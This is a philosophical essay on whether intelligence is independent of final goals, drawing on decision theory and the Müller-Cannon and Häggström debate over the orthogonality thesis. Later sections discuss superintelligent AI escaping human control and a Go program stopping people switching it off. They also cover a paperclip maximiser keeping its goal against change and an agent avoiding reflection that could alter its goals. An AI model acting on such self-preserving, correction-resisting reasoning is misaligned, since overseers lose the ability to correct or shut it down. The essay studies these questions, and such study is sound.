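A different worry is that desires might themselves be beliefs about what is good. Suppose you believe it would be good to appoint the better philosopher, so you vote for her instead of your old friend. Your desire to appoint her may be that same belief. If all desires were like this, an agent that got better at forming beliefs would also come to have better desires, which would count against the independence claim.

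The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1988, and more simply in 1996, that a rational agent's desires can't match its beliefs about the good in this way. As Hájek and Pettit present it, the view he attacked is that for every proposition A there is another proposition, roughly "A is good", such that the agent's desire for A always equals its credence that A is good, with both on a scale from 0 to 1:

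V(A) = C(A is good)

This has to remain true however the agent's credences change. Suppose the agent becomes certain of A. Its credence that A is good becomes whatever it previously was on the supposition that A is true. Lewis takes the desirability of A to stay where it was, because in Jeffrey's formula it depends only on the ways in which A could be true and how probable each is, given A. So V(A) must also equal C(A is good, given A). It follows that

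C(A is good, given A) = C(A is good)

An agent's confidence that something would be good must therefore never depend on whether it happens. But ordinary learning can create such a dependence. Suppose a woman is unsure whether the council will build a bypass and whether a bypass would be good, and gives each of the four combinations a credence of 1/4. Her credence that it would be good is 1/2, and it is still 1/2 on the supposition that the council builds it. Then she learns that this council turns down only good schemes. That rules out the combination in which the bypass is bad and the council rejects it, and leaves the other three at 1/3 each. Her credence that the bypass would be good is now 2/3, but it is still 1/2 on the supposition that the council builds it, so her desire can't equal both.

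Hájek and Pettit accept the proof and add that it would still apply if "equals" were weakened to "nearly equals" or "is proportional to". But they point out that Lewis keeps the proposition "A is good" fixed while the credences change. If what "good" refers to depends on the agent's state of mind, it can change when she learns something, and the equality may still hold. On a simple subjectivist view, for instance, "the bypass would be good" means "I approve of the bypass", so its content varies from person to person.

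Lewis anticipated this move and thought it too easy. For almost any desire, there will be some proposition in which the agent has a matching credence, but that is no reason to think the proposition is about what is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit reply that in respectable theories of right action, what "right" picks out already varies with what the agent believes. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by how much good they promote, say that the right option is the one with the best expected results by the agent's own credences, and they can say this while holding that goodness is objective.

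This reply allows that judging an act right and wanting to do it may go together, but it does little to help critics of the independence claim. On the subjectivist version, the saboteur can truly say that floods are good, because he approves of them. On the consequentialist version, an agent who wants to do what is right will want objectively good results, but we still need to explain why a skilful agent would want to do what is right.

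Lewis's argument doesn't establish the independence claim either. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) holds that a rational person desires things to the extent of their *expected* goodness. If the woman thinks that the bypass has a 0.2 chance of being excellent (worth 1), a 0.6 chance of being middling (worth 0.5) and a 0.2 chance of being useless (worth 0), then she should want it to degree 0.5, although her credence that it would be excellent is only 0.2. This is the ordinary formula for expected utility, with goodness as the utility function. So decision theory allows an agent to want exactly what it thinks good, as long as goodness comes in degrees, but doesn't require every agent to be like that.

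Some philosophers reject the proof itself. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, argues that it rests on an assumption that Lewis's own principles show to be false. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) similarly argues that one of the proof's assumptions, Invariance, conflicts with the standard version of Jeffrey's theory. Invariance is roughly the assumption that how desirable something is doesn't depend on whether it is true, and Lewis uses it when he says that becoming certain of A leaves V(A) unchanged. Even without Invariance, however, the paper refutes every version of the desire-as-belief view on which goodness has only two levels, including the simple version.

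### When the agent may be making mistakes

The theorems about choice assume that the agent's preferences are consistent, and people's often aren't. Kim describes an experiment in which students chose between a job that paid $31,500 with 15 days of holiday and one that paid $36,500 with 5 days. Later they saw the first job again and said what salary would make a job with 5 days of holiday just as good. Most chose the second job but then named a salary above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the first. If they had a settled preference at all, one of these answers presumably misrepresents it, but we can't tell which without knowing how they make mistakes.

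Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in general. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her skill and biases. Even an observer who knew exactly what she would do in every situation couldn't work out what she values, because any reward function fits her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Such a planner always exists, because one can be defined to produce her actual behaviour whatever reward function it is given.

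The saboteur's behaviour fits at least four descriptions. He may want the flood and be good at causing it. He may want the dam to stand but always choose the act that is worst for that end, though this fits exactly only if he also enjoys the hard work of weakening the dam. He may want nothing and simply behave this way. Or he may want only to do, at each moment, exactly what he is doing. An observer who wanted to help him would have trouble, because whatever she did, some set of values that fits his behaviour would make her help at least half as bad as the worst possible help.

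Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation favours the wrong ones, even though the second, third and fourth descriptions look contrived. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits someone's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour. Once a program can do that, adding a planner that ignores values, or a reward for doing whatever the person does, takes only a few more steps. Such trivial explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation could be. Reversing both the values and the planner also takes very little extra code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish the man who wants the flood from the man who always fails to prevent it.

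A sensible explanation of a real person's choices needs more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what they really valued would have to give the size of the bias for each product and each person. It would also depend on judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures and sometimes change when a person thinks again.

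The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture and support it mostly with informal arguments. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation was very short. So they have to assume a "reasonable" language, and nobody has settled what counts as one.

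People often agree about what others want and when those others are being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share some assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that we can't have learned them by observation alone. They mention one promising attempt to build in such an assumption. It first models a person as rational apart from random errors, then adjusts the model to fit her systematic errors.

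### Whether any of this threatens the independence claim

The results about Savage's and Jeffrey's theories concern what one can infer from an agent's choices, whereas the independence claim concerns which combinations of competence and ends an agent could have. If you know only that two numbers multiply to 5, you can't tell whether they are 0.5 and 10 or 0.25 and 20, but there are still two numbers. Similarly, the simple agent that chooses from a finite list of policies has its model of the world and its utility function as separate parts. Someone who saw only its choices might not be able to reconstruct either, but we can still replace one and leave the other alone.

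People who think that beliefs and desires are nothing more than patterns in an agent's choices can't give that answer. For them, there may be no fact about which walker they are looking at. But they can still accept a version of the independence claim: highly competent agents might rank outcomes in opposite orders, even if there is no exact fact about how strong each agent's desires are. Every way of trading probability against value described above, in Savage's framework or in Jeffrey's, preserves the order of the agent's preferences, so none of them turns a saboteur who would rather see the dam fail, whatever state it is in, into someone who would rather see it stand.

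Armstrong and Mindermann's result goes further, because it allows an agent's values to be the exact reverse of what they seem. But to choose the worst act for his ends every time, the man who wants the dam to stand would have to predict the results of his acts as well as a competent saboteur does. He would be a very odd agent, excellent at evaluating evidence but hopeless at choosing. The definition of instrumental rationality requires both skills, so we can rule him out if we already know that the agent is instrumentally rational. This doesn't rule out a man who wants only to do whatever he is doing at each moment. He always gets what he wants, and he would act as the saboteur would in every situation, so changing his circumstances wouldn't expose him. To rule him out, we need an assumption about which values are likely.

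The proof that any values can go with any behaviour doesn't support the independence claim. That claim requires agents that pursue strange ends well, but the planner that makes an arbitrary set of values fit the behaviour usually pursues those values very badly.

The result does make the claim harder to test on real minds. We can't judge an agent's competence from its behaviour without some idea of its goals, or its goals without some idea of its competence. Someone who sees the saboteur blow up the wrong wall can conclude that he is bad at demolition only by assuming that he wanted to flood the valley. Asking an agent for predictions and checking them would show how well it predicts only if it wanted to answer accurately.

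## Whether optimal choice can be defined without limiting what is valued

The engineer and the saboteur each had numbers for how much they valued a standing dam and a failed one, so it was easy to say which act was best for each of them. Most agents have only preferences, but in 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved when preferences yield such numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of their theorem, a person's preferences among lotteries fit the expected utility formula, for some utility function, if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms.

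Completeness requires that, of any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. Continuity requires that if she ranks B between A and C, then she is indifferent between B and some lottery whose prizes are A and C. (Measuring how much the traveller wanted to go to Bangkok relied on Continuity.) Independence requires that if she likes B at least as much as A, then she likes a lottery with B as one of its prizes at least as much as the same lottery with A in place of B.

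These axioms apply to things people want for their own sake as well as to means. Someone who prefers health to fame, fame to knowledge and knowledge to health violates Transitivity, even if all three are final ends and she is very good at getting each of them. So if picking the best action means satisfying the axioms, the second half of the definition limits how an agent can rank her ends. How much this matters depends on why anyone should obey the axioms and on which preferences they rule out.

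### Paying to stay at home

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Suppose he would pay £10 to swap any of these options for one he prefers. He plans to stay at home, but pays a dealer £10 to go mountaineering instead, another £10 to swap that for Rome, and another £10 to swap Rome for staying at home. This series of trades, called a money pump, leaves him with his original plan and £30 poorer, and the dealer can then repeat it.

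Maurice could avoid losing £30 if he knew which offers were coming and a refusal ended the series. He could work out that accepting Rome would leave him at home and £30 down. He would rather go mountaineering, so he would stop after the first swap, having paid £10 for something he prefers to what he had. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore sets a stricter test, in which the agent must end up paying for something he could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what decisions he would face.

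A different series of offers passes this test. The dealer first offers to let Maurice stay at home for £10. If he declines, she offers him Rome, and if he declines that too, he chooses between mountaineering and staying at home, both free. Maurice reasons backwards. At the last step he would go mountaineering, so at the second he would take Rome, and so his first choice is between Rome and staying at home for £10. He pays the £10, even though he could have stayed at home for free by declining both offers and then choosing to stay at home.

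### Whether incoherence costs anything

In this example, all the harm to Maurice comes from the dealer. Bostrom points out that an agent with incoherent credences stands to lose little from them if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookie or has a policy of not betting, and that correcting them takes effort. Similarly, if nobody is selling Maurice weekends, he seems to have no strong instrumental reason to change his preferences.

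Even without a dealer, he has no best choice if all three weekends are open to him at once. So the definition of instrumental rationality already rules out circular preferences, at least among options an agent faces together.

Completeness is harder to defend in this way. Suppose a grant-maker can't say whether it is better to teach two more people to read or to help two more people live to sixty. She isn't indifferent, because adding £100 to the literacy grant wouldn't settle the matter. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, she satisfies Completeness automatically, since she would have to choose something. But if a preference is a judgement about which option is better, she may not have one. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann's remark that Completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

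One can try to money-pump the grant-maker too. Suppose she has the literacy grant and lets a colleague swap it for the clinic grant, then lets him swap that for a literacy grant £100 smaller. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with something she likes less than what she had. She can prevent this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She then keeps the clinic grant, and the policy never makes her act against a preference, because she had none between the clinic grant and the smaller literacy one. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. This pump, for example, works only if she ignores the options she has turned down.

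Credences can have gaps as well. Suppose the engineer can say only that the chance of the dam failing is between 0.05 and 0.3. Reinforcing it is worth 90 to her whatever the chance, weakening it is worth −10, and leaving it alone is worth anything from 70 to 95. She can rule out weakening it, but neither of the other two acts is better than the other across the whole range. Under a cautious rule, she chooses the act with the highest minimum, which is reinforcing the dam. Another rule ranks acts by a weighted average of their minimum and maximum. Under that rule, she leaves the dam alone if she gives the minimum less than a fifth of the weight.

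Jesse Clifton and a co-author describe a rule for such cases called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Roughly, it identifies the plans that an agent's imprecise credences permit, and the agent picks one of them. An agent that follows the rule avoids sure losses without adopting a precise credence. Clifton and the co-author conclude that arguments from sure loss don't establish how an agent should decide. The arguments show only that an agent is open to such losses unless somebody could model its behaviour as maximising expected utility with some prior and some utility function. That prior and utility function might have nothing to do with what the agent believes.

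Even so, incomplete preferences can cause trouble without anyone exploiting them. Suppose the grant-maker can't decide between two ways of weighing her aims. On the first, the literacy programme is worth 3 and the clinic 0. On the second, these values are reversed. A mixed programme is worth 1 on both. Tossing a coin between literacy and the clinic has an expected value of 1.5 on both, so it seems she should prefer the toss to the mixed programme. But she doesn't prefer either result of the toss to the mixed programme, because each is worth 0 on one of the weightings. Negative Dominance forbids preferences like this, and *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that it conflicts with Independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. So an agent that gives up Completeness may also have to give up Independence or Negative Dominance, though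 both looked harmless.

### Broome's dilemma

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses "Humean" for someone who thinks that no preference is irrational. A moderate Humean also thinks that some patterns of preference, such as Maurice's circle, are irrational, while an extreme Humean does not. Most people who accept both the axioms and the independence claim are presumably moderate Humeans, a position Broome thinks is unstable.

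Maurice explains his preferences by saying that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, while choosing Rome over the mountains makes him look cultured. So staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different and worse outcome than staying at home after turning down Rome. His preferences then form a single ranking, from best to worst: staying at home (having turned down Rome), Rome, mountaineering, staying at home (having turned down the mountains).

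This also changes how we interpret what happened with the dealer. Maurice paid her £10 and ended up with a weekend at home, which he could have had for free only by turning down the mountains at the last step and looking like a coward. On his description, he paid the £10 to avoid looking like a coward, and he did avoid it. The money pump can't show that his description is wrong, because whether he lost anything depends on that description.

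Sometimes a redescription is obviously right. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but chooses the small apple over the big one because it would be rude to leave the host the small one. These choices form a cycle, yet the guest is clearly not confused. But if we may always describe outcomes this finely, we can explain away any cycle by counting what someone turned down as part of what she gets. Transitivity then rules out no pattern of choices between pairs of options.

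To prevent this, Broome suggests two alternative principles. One is to count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to describe outcomes as finely as we like but require people to be indifferent between some of them. Either way, something besides consistency has to determine which differences it is rational to care about. If looking like a coward isn't one of them, Maurice is irrational because of what he cares about, which no Humean can accept. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either become extreme or stop being Humeans.

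James Dreier thinks we can solve this problem by asking Maurice whether he cares about the relation between going mountaineering and the alternative of staying at home. If he does, he should prefer staying at home, having turned down only Rome, to mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, but he can consider it. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences went in a circle, or had noticed and didn't care, he is irrational after all.

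Mamou objects that this test can give the wrong answer. Mauricette has the same circle of preferences as Maurice, but hers arises because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She seems as reasonable as he does, but she fails the test because she prefers mountaineering to staying at home whatever else was on offer. One could also test her other preferences, but people would then have to work through a great many impossible choices before they could call themselves rational. Mamou argues instead that decision theory assumes a description that captures everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory would be needed to judge whether the description is legitimate.

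I think Dreier has the right idea, even if his test needs work. Whether Maurice cares about looking like a coward is a fact about Maurice, and we can use it to describe his options without deciding whether he ought to care. The axioms then rule out some patterns of choice, because a man who doesn't mind looking like a coward can't defend his choices by saying he wanted to avoid it. But this won't fully satisfy Broome, whose complaint is about what he calls practical preferences. An agent that cared enough about what it had turned down could still choose between pairs of options in any pattern and be consistent.

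### Allais's lotteries

The economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known problem for Independence in the early 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

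Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is certain, but prefer L3 to L4, because they will probably get nothing anyway and might as well try for the bigger prize. No utility function for money fits both preferences. The last column is the same within each pair, so it cancels out. Preferring L2 to L1 then requires

0.34 × U($2,400) > 0.01 × U($0) + 0.33 × U($2,500)

and preferring L3 to L4 requires the opposite.

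Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox* that Allais offered his example as an argument about "the rational man", so Allais was claiming more than that people make mistakes. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden describe in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* how Leonard Savage first made choices in the problem that violated his own theory, and then convinced himself that he had made an error.

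As with Maurice, we can redescribe the outcomes. Someone who gets nothing from L1 has turned down a certain $2,400, and might regret that bitterly. Suppose she values money in proportion to its amount. Without the regret, L1 is worth $2,409 to her and L2 is worth $2,400. If the regret would be as bad as losing more than $900, a 1 percent chance of it lowers the value of L1 by more than $9, and she should choose L2. She can still prefer L3, which is worth $825, to L4, which is worth $816. Her preferences now satisfy Independence, but only because we included the regret in the outcomes. A critic who thinks she shouldn't care about the regret is making a judgement about her ends.

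### Attitudes to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak accounts for Allais's preferences without redescribing anything. In her theory, getting $0 is equally bad in every lottery, but how much it counts against a lottery depends partly on what else might have happened. She adds a risk function r, which represents how willing someone is to trade chances of something good for risks of something bad. With prizes of $0, $2,400 and $2,500, and $0 worth 0, the value of a lottery is

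r(chance of at least $2,400) × U($2,400) + r(chance of $2,500) × (U($2,500) − U($2,400))

If r leaves every probability unchanged, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose instead that someone values money in proportion to its amount, and r raises each probability to the power 1.2. This lowers 0.99 to about 0.988, 0.34 to 0.274 and 0.33 to 0.264, and leaves 1 unchanged. L1 is then worth about 2,398 and L2 is worth 2,400, while L3 is worth about 661 and L4 about 658. She therefore makes Allais's choices, L2 over L1 and L3 over L4, even though regret plays no part in how she values the outcomes.

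If Buchak is right, two people could agree on the probability and value of every outcome and still rationally choose different acts because one of them is more cautious. "The best action given the resulting predictions and one's ends" would then be an incomplete definition, unless we count caution as one of the ends. Wolfgang Schwarz notes that Richard Pettigrew has shown how to restate Buchak's model as expected utility by redescribing the outcomes. Schwarz suspects that people use the name "decision theory" for different projects. One puts everything an agent cares about into the utility function, while the other gives utilities only to material goods and changes the rule for choosing.

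Someone with Allais's preferences may also accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Suppose she has L4 and pays $1 to swap it for L3. The organiser then tells her whether her ticket is above 34. If it is, she gets nothing and has lost $1. If it isn't, she has a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but she may now prefer a certain $2,400 and pay another $1 for it. Whatever ticket she draws, she ends up with less than if she had kept L4.

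She can avoid this by deciding at the start to take L3 and keep it. This is Edward McClennen's idea of resolute choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) develops it by treating a person as a series of selves who cooperate, either by committing themselves to rule out certain decisions or by following an earlier self's recommendations to some extent. An agent that does this can depart from expected utility without choosing a plan that is worse whatever happens. But the later self has to pass up a guaranteed $2,400 that she would now rather have. On time-slice rationality, a view that Clifton and the co-author mention, each self is a separate decision-maker, and the later one needn't protect the earlier one from a loss.

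### Two verdicts on the same prediction

Newcomb's problem shows that "best given the predictions" can be ambiguous even for someone with precise credences who cares only about money. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice people make. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given the choice:

EU(closed box only) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

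EU(both boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

It recommends taking only the closed box, and would do so for any predictor who was right more than 50.05 percent of the time. Causal decision theory starts from your credence q that the million is already in the closed box, which your choice can't affect:

EU(closed box only) = q × $1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

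Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

A hundred people who take only the closed box can expect $99 million between them, while a hundred who take both boxes can expect $1.1 million. A causal decision theorist will deny that this shows the first group chose better, because each person in the second group would have left with $1,000 less by taking only the closed box. Doody objects that evidential decision theory sometimes recommends one option even when you are certain that another would turn out better. Clifton and a co-author deny that we can settle such disputes by picking the theory that "wins", and in this case each side defines winning differently.

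Neither theory restricts what an agent may want. You could replace the money with paperclips or kilos of explosive, and the same disagreement would arise.

### How much coherence excludes

Suppose an agent compares three outcomes in pairs and is never indifferent. There are eight possible sets of answers, of which six are rankings and two are circular. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion sets of answers, but only about 3.6 million are rankings, so Transitivity excludes nearly all of them. But it doesn't exclude any single preference, because each outcome in a pair is higher in half of the rankings. The saboteur's ranking is the reverse of the engineer's, and it satisfies all four axioms if hers does.

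Requiring coherence therefore only slightly weakens the claim that instrumental rationality is independent of which single final end an agent has. The claim that an agent could have any *set* of ends would be false, though Yudkowsky had already excluded circular preferences.

Broome's principles might go further, since a principle that determined which differences it is rational to care about could rule out caring, as Parfit's man does, about whether a pain comes on a Tuesday. But as with Korsgaard's argument, this would threaten the independence claim only if agents that broke the principle were worse at prediction or choice, and Broome's argument gives no reason to think they would be.

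Continuity does exclude some ends because of their content, but not the ones that critics of the saboteur would want to exclude. Someone might think that she must never kill an innocent person, and give this priority over everything else even when the risk is tiny. No chance of a benefit, however large, would make up for the slightest extra risk of killing an innocent person, so her preferences violate Continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a view has strange consequences, since many acts carry some small risk of killing an innocent person. But she can still rank her options, first by that risk and then, where the risks are equal, by everything else she cares about. She can do this without a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, and she can be as good as anyone at finding the option she ranks highest.

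## Whether final ends survive reflection

So far, the saboteur has wanted the flood throughout and has applied his intelligence to gauges, guards and explosives. He could also use it to ask why he wants the valley under water. People who examine their ends this way sometimes change them. If every sufficiently competent agent did this and they all arrived at similar ends, the independence claim would be false, even if unreflective agents could want anything at all.

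### Four ways an end can change

The saboteur may discover that he never wanted the flood for its own sake. He wanted to get rid of the company that bought his family's farm, and he had been planning the flood for so long that he forgot why. If the company goes bankrupt, he no longer has a reason to cause the flood. His final end hasn't changed, though he now knows what it is. This is consistent with the independence claim, which is about final ends.

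He may also find that two of his ends conflict. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) points out that such conflicts often make people reflect on their goals. Suppose his sister lives in the valley. If he already cares more about her than about the flood, he only has to work out how likely she is to drown. If he has never settled which matters more, he has to decide, but the ends he started with don't tell him how, and the independence claim allows either choice.

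As he learns more about the world, he may discover that his end was defined in terms of something that doesn't exist, such as a river god he wanted to appease with the flood. The independence claim can allow for this too, but it takes more explaining.

Finally, he may know that he wants the flood for its own sake and that it conflicts with nothing else he wants, yet still conclude that it isn't worth wanting. The independence claim is consistent with some agents reaching this conclusion, but not with competence alone leading all or nearly all agents to it.

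### Ends that fit nothing in the world

An agent that adopts a better model of the world may find that the model contains nothing its end refers to. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent switches to quantum mechanics, its new model may not include atoms. It then can't rank its options until it decides what in the new model corresponds to temperature.

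AIXI avoids the problem because it can recognise its rewards whatever it comes to believe about their causes. But de Blanc wants agents to care about the world beyond their senses, so he needs a way to translate their ends. His method matches each state in the new model with states in the old one, using probabilities where the match is uncertain. It looks for the matching that best allows each model to reproduce the other's predictions. If φ(t given s) is the probability that new state s matches old state t, then

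U_new(s) = the sum, over all old states t, of φ(t given s) × U_old(t)

He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to be at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at one of the ends. It then learns that there are five positions. A computer search matches each old end with the same end of the new corridor, and matches the new middle position about equally with the old second and third positions. So the agent still wants to be at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

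The answer is less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the third place from the left. The same matching gives the fourth of the five places a value of 1 and the third a value of about 0.5, because the method uses how the places are connected and ignores their names. An agent that had been counting from the left would presumably go to the third place. Further observation of the corridor would not show which choice is right.

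De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He adds that humans have ontological crises too, and that we should find out how they resolve them.

In these cases, learning more changes what an agent pursues, which somewhat limits the independence claim. A competent agent that knows there is no river god can't go on trying to appease him. Some ugly ends might disappear in the same way, such as preserving the purity of a race that turns out not to exist. But the agent that stops appeasing the god could then please the people who worship him, look after the river, or give up the project, and its evidence doesn't favour any of these. Other ends concern ordinary things, such as floods and paperclips, and no revolution in physics so far has shown that these don't exist.

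### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon argue that a truly intelligent agent could reject an end as not worth having, and that this undermines a well-known argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, by which they mean a risk of human extinction. As they reconstruct it, the argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

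They accept both premises but think the argument is invalid because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, but much more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. The problem remains even if general intelligence includes the instrumental kind, because the thesis would then be true of only part of a superintelligence's intelligence.

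They then try using one meaning throughout. If it is general intelligence, the machine should be able to reflect on its goals, since humans can. They list four ways in which reflection might still fail to change it:

1. It might be unable to reflect on its goals.
2. It might be able to reflect on them but not do so.
3. It might reflect on them but never revise them.
4. It might revise them but not act on the new ones.

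They find all four implausible because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that intelligent agents can change their ends by reflecting, but not that all of them would. The orthogonality thesis requires only that some possible agents would not.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would threaten humanity. Programs already play Go better than any human, and they are harmless because they never consider anything beyond the board. A dangerous program would have to realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can step back as far as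 the general does would stop before realising that some things are more important than winning at Go.

The example of the general suggests that an agent can revise a means and keep its end. She gives up the battle to win the war. A machine that stops people from switching it off so that it can win at Go does the same sort of thing. It has predicted that it can't win if it is switched off, which requires a broad view of the world but no doubt about whether winning is worthwhile.

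### By what standard an agent would switch

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies to each of the four possibilities. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since otherwise it wouldn't be superintelligent. He also agrees that it would act on any revised goals, because he takes a machine's goals to be whatever it acts towards. He thinks it would probably reflect on its final goal sometimes, though he doesn't know how often, but would rarely or never revise it.

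Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and since it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching usually wouldn't lead to more paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

Häggström describes one situation in which a paperclip maximiser would give up its final goal. A more powerful machine orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. If it obeys, the other machine will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. If it refuses, the other machine will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across. The maximiser adopts the new goal because doing so will lead to the most paperclips.

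The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent paperclip-making machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, rather than simply making paperclips. This answer comes close to making his view true by definition, because one could redescribe any change of final goal in the same way. He later concedes that the answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which would be false if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey.

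Häggström's main argument also treats reflection as a choice between keeping an end and replacing it. People's ends often change without their choosing a replacement. If the saboteur imagined the drowned valley vividly enough, he might stop wanting it, even if he had planned to go on wanting it. Häggström gives a good reason why the paperclip maximiser wouldn't decide to change its goal, but not why thinking about the goal couldn't change it. Whether that could happen depends on how the agent works. An agent that foresaw such a change would have a reason to avoid thinking about its goal in that way.

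Müller and Cannon also object that defenders of the orthogonality thesis allow a superintelligent Go player to realise that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. Häggström replies that the machine can certainly consider the claim about promises but may not accept it. Greater intelligence can make an agent less likely to accept a claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means better for winning at Go, the claim about promises is false. If it means something like producing less suffering, the machine may agree that the claim is true but not care.

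Dung similarly distinguishes being able to reconsider a goal from having a motive to change it. A superintelligence that wants only paperclips could be like his professor of ethics who doesn't care about ethics, and have no motive to want anything else. Müller and Cannon discuss whether a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation, but they suggest that such a machine might have no motivation at all and ask whether it would then be dangerous. But a paperclip maximiser and the saboteur both have plenty of motivation.

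Dung considers the objection that humans regularly revise their final goals. He replies that our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This would preserve the claim that final goals are stable, but a lifelong devotion to justice or music would no longer count as a final end. He also replies that intelligence and final goals might be linked in humans but not in AI. That is enough to defend a thesis about which agents are possible, though the thesis may then describe people poorly.

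### Letting a sensor decide

One objection to Häggström's argument is that it would protect any belief as well as any end. An agent that thinks the sky is green expects that it would believe something false if it changed its mind, so it seems to have a reason to keep its belief. Arbital answers that the agent will normally allow that the sky might be blue, which gives it a reason to check.

Suppose the agent is 90 percent confident that the sky is green and will get ten paperclips if it names the right colour. It can expect nine paperclips if it answers now, and 9.9 if it first consults a sensor that is right 99 percent of the time and gives the sensor's answer. So wanting paperclips gives it a reason to let the sensor correct its belief. Now suppose someone offers to connect the agent's goals to a lamp, which has a 50 percent chance of turning red and making the agent want staples instead.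 If it would otherwise make 100 paperclips, it can expect only 50 with the lamp connected, so it has no reason to accept.

This asymmetry doesn't come from the formula for expected utility. Müller and Cannon quote a remark by the philosopher O. B. Vassend that nothing in the formal theory prevents people from updating their utilities and leaving their probabilities alone. When the engineer's gauge reads positive, for instance, she could keep her credence in failure at 0.2. She would then multiply all her values by 0.9 for the case in which the dam would fail if left alone, and by 0.3 for the case in which it would stand:

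| Act | Updating her credence | Updating her utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 57.1 | 24 |
| Reinforce it | 90 | 37.8 |
| Weaken it | −10 | −4.2 |

Every figure on the right is 0.42 times the one on the left, so she reinforces the dam either way. As with the two walkers and their umbrellas, both sets of figures describe the same preferences, and no reading of them would make her want the dam to fail.

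However, beliefs can be as resistant to change as ends. If the agent were completely certain that the sky was green, or that every sensor gave false readings, it would see no point in checking. Arbital accepts that all priors are stable under reflection by default. The agent consults the sensor because it is uncertain about something that matters to its ends.

A moral realist might say that an agent can be uncertain in the same way about which ends are good, and could use moral arguments as evidence. This works if the agent already wants to do whatever is good. Such an agent might stop making paperclips after hearing a convincing argument, and would be right to do so by its own standards. But an agent that wants only paperclips would treat the argument as information about what is good and keep making paperclips.

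### Agents that don't know what they want

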